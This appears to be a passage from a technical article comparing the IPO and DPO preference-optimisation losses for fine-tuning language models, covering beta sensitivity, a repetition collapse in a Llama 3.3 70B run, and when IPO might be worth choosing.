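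It is less clear whether IPO is less sensitive to its settings than DPO. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, IPO's results barely changed between β = 0.1 and β = 1, while DPO collapsed late in training. But the best β for IPO varied fifty-fold across Gorbatovski and colleagues' tasks, compared with thirty-three-fold for DPO. Averaged over the three best settings on the 8B chat model, IPO scored 27.1% and DPO 26.2%, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.7 points. Neither loss was noticeably more sensitive near the optimum, but these averages don't show how either performs at its worst settings.

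In practice, DPO has often needed careful tuning because β has so much influence, whereas Azar and colleagues' objection to it is that β loses its influence. In one run for *Cultivating Pluralism*, Llama 3.3 70B collapsed into counting or repeating itself at the end of its responses when β was 0.05. Raising β to 0.2 stopped this, although a tabular policy would have had no finite optimum at any β, because each prompt supplied three pairs with the same chosen response, which never lost. A lower learning rate might also have worked, since the run used 2 × 10^−5, twenty times the highest rate in the tuned comparison.

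The evidence suggests that the missing minimum seldom matters when training makes one pass over tens of thousands of pairs. Over-optimisation in such runs starts early with both losses, and a developer can detect it with either one by sampling the model's responses during training. Lambert goes further and judges the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data, which is consistent with the similar results from tuned pairwise losses.

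The case for IPO is stronger when a developer has only a few hundred preference pairs, plans to train on them for many epochs and cannot run a hyperparameter sweep. These conditions are the closest to the toy experiments, but nobody has carefully compared the two losses under them. To benefit from IPO, the developer would have to check whether the code averages over tokens, then choose a β that lets training reach the target.
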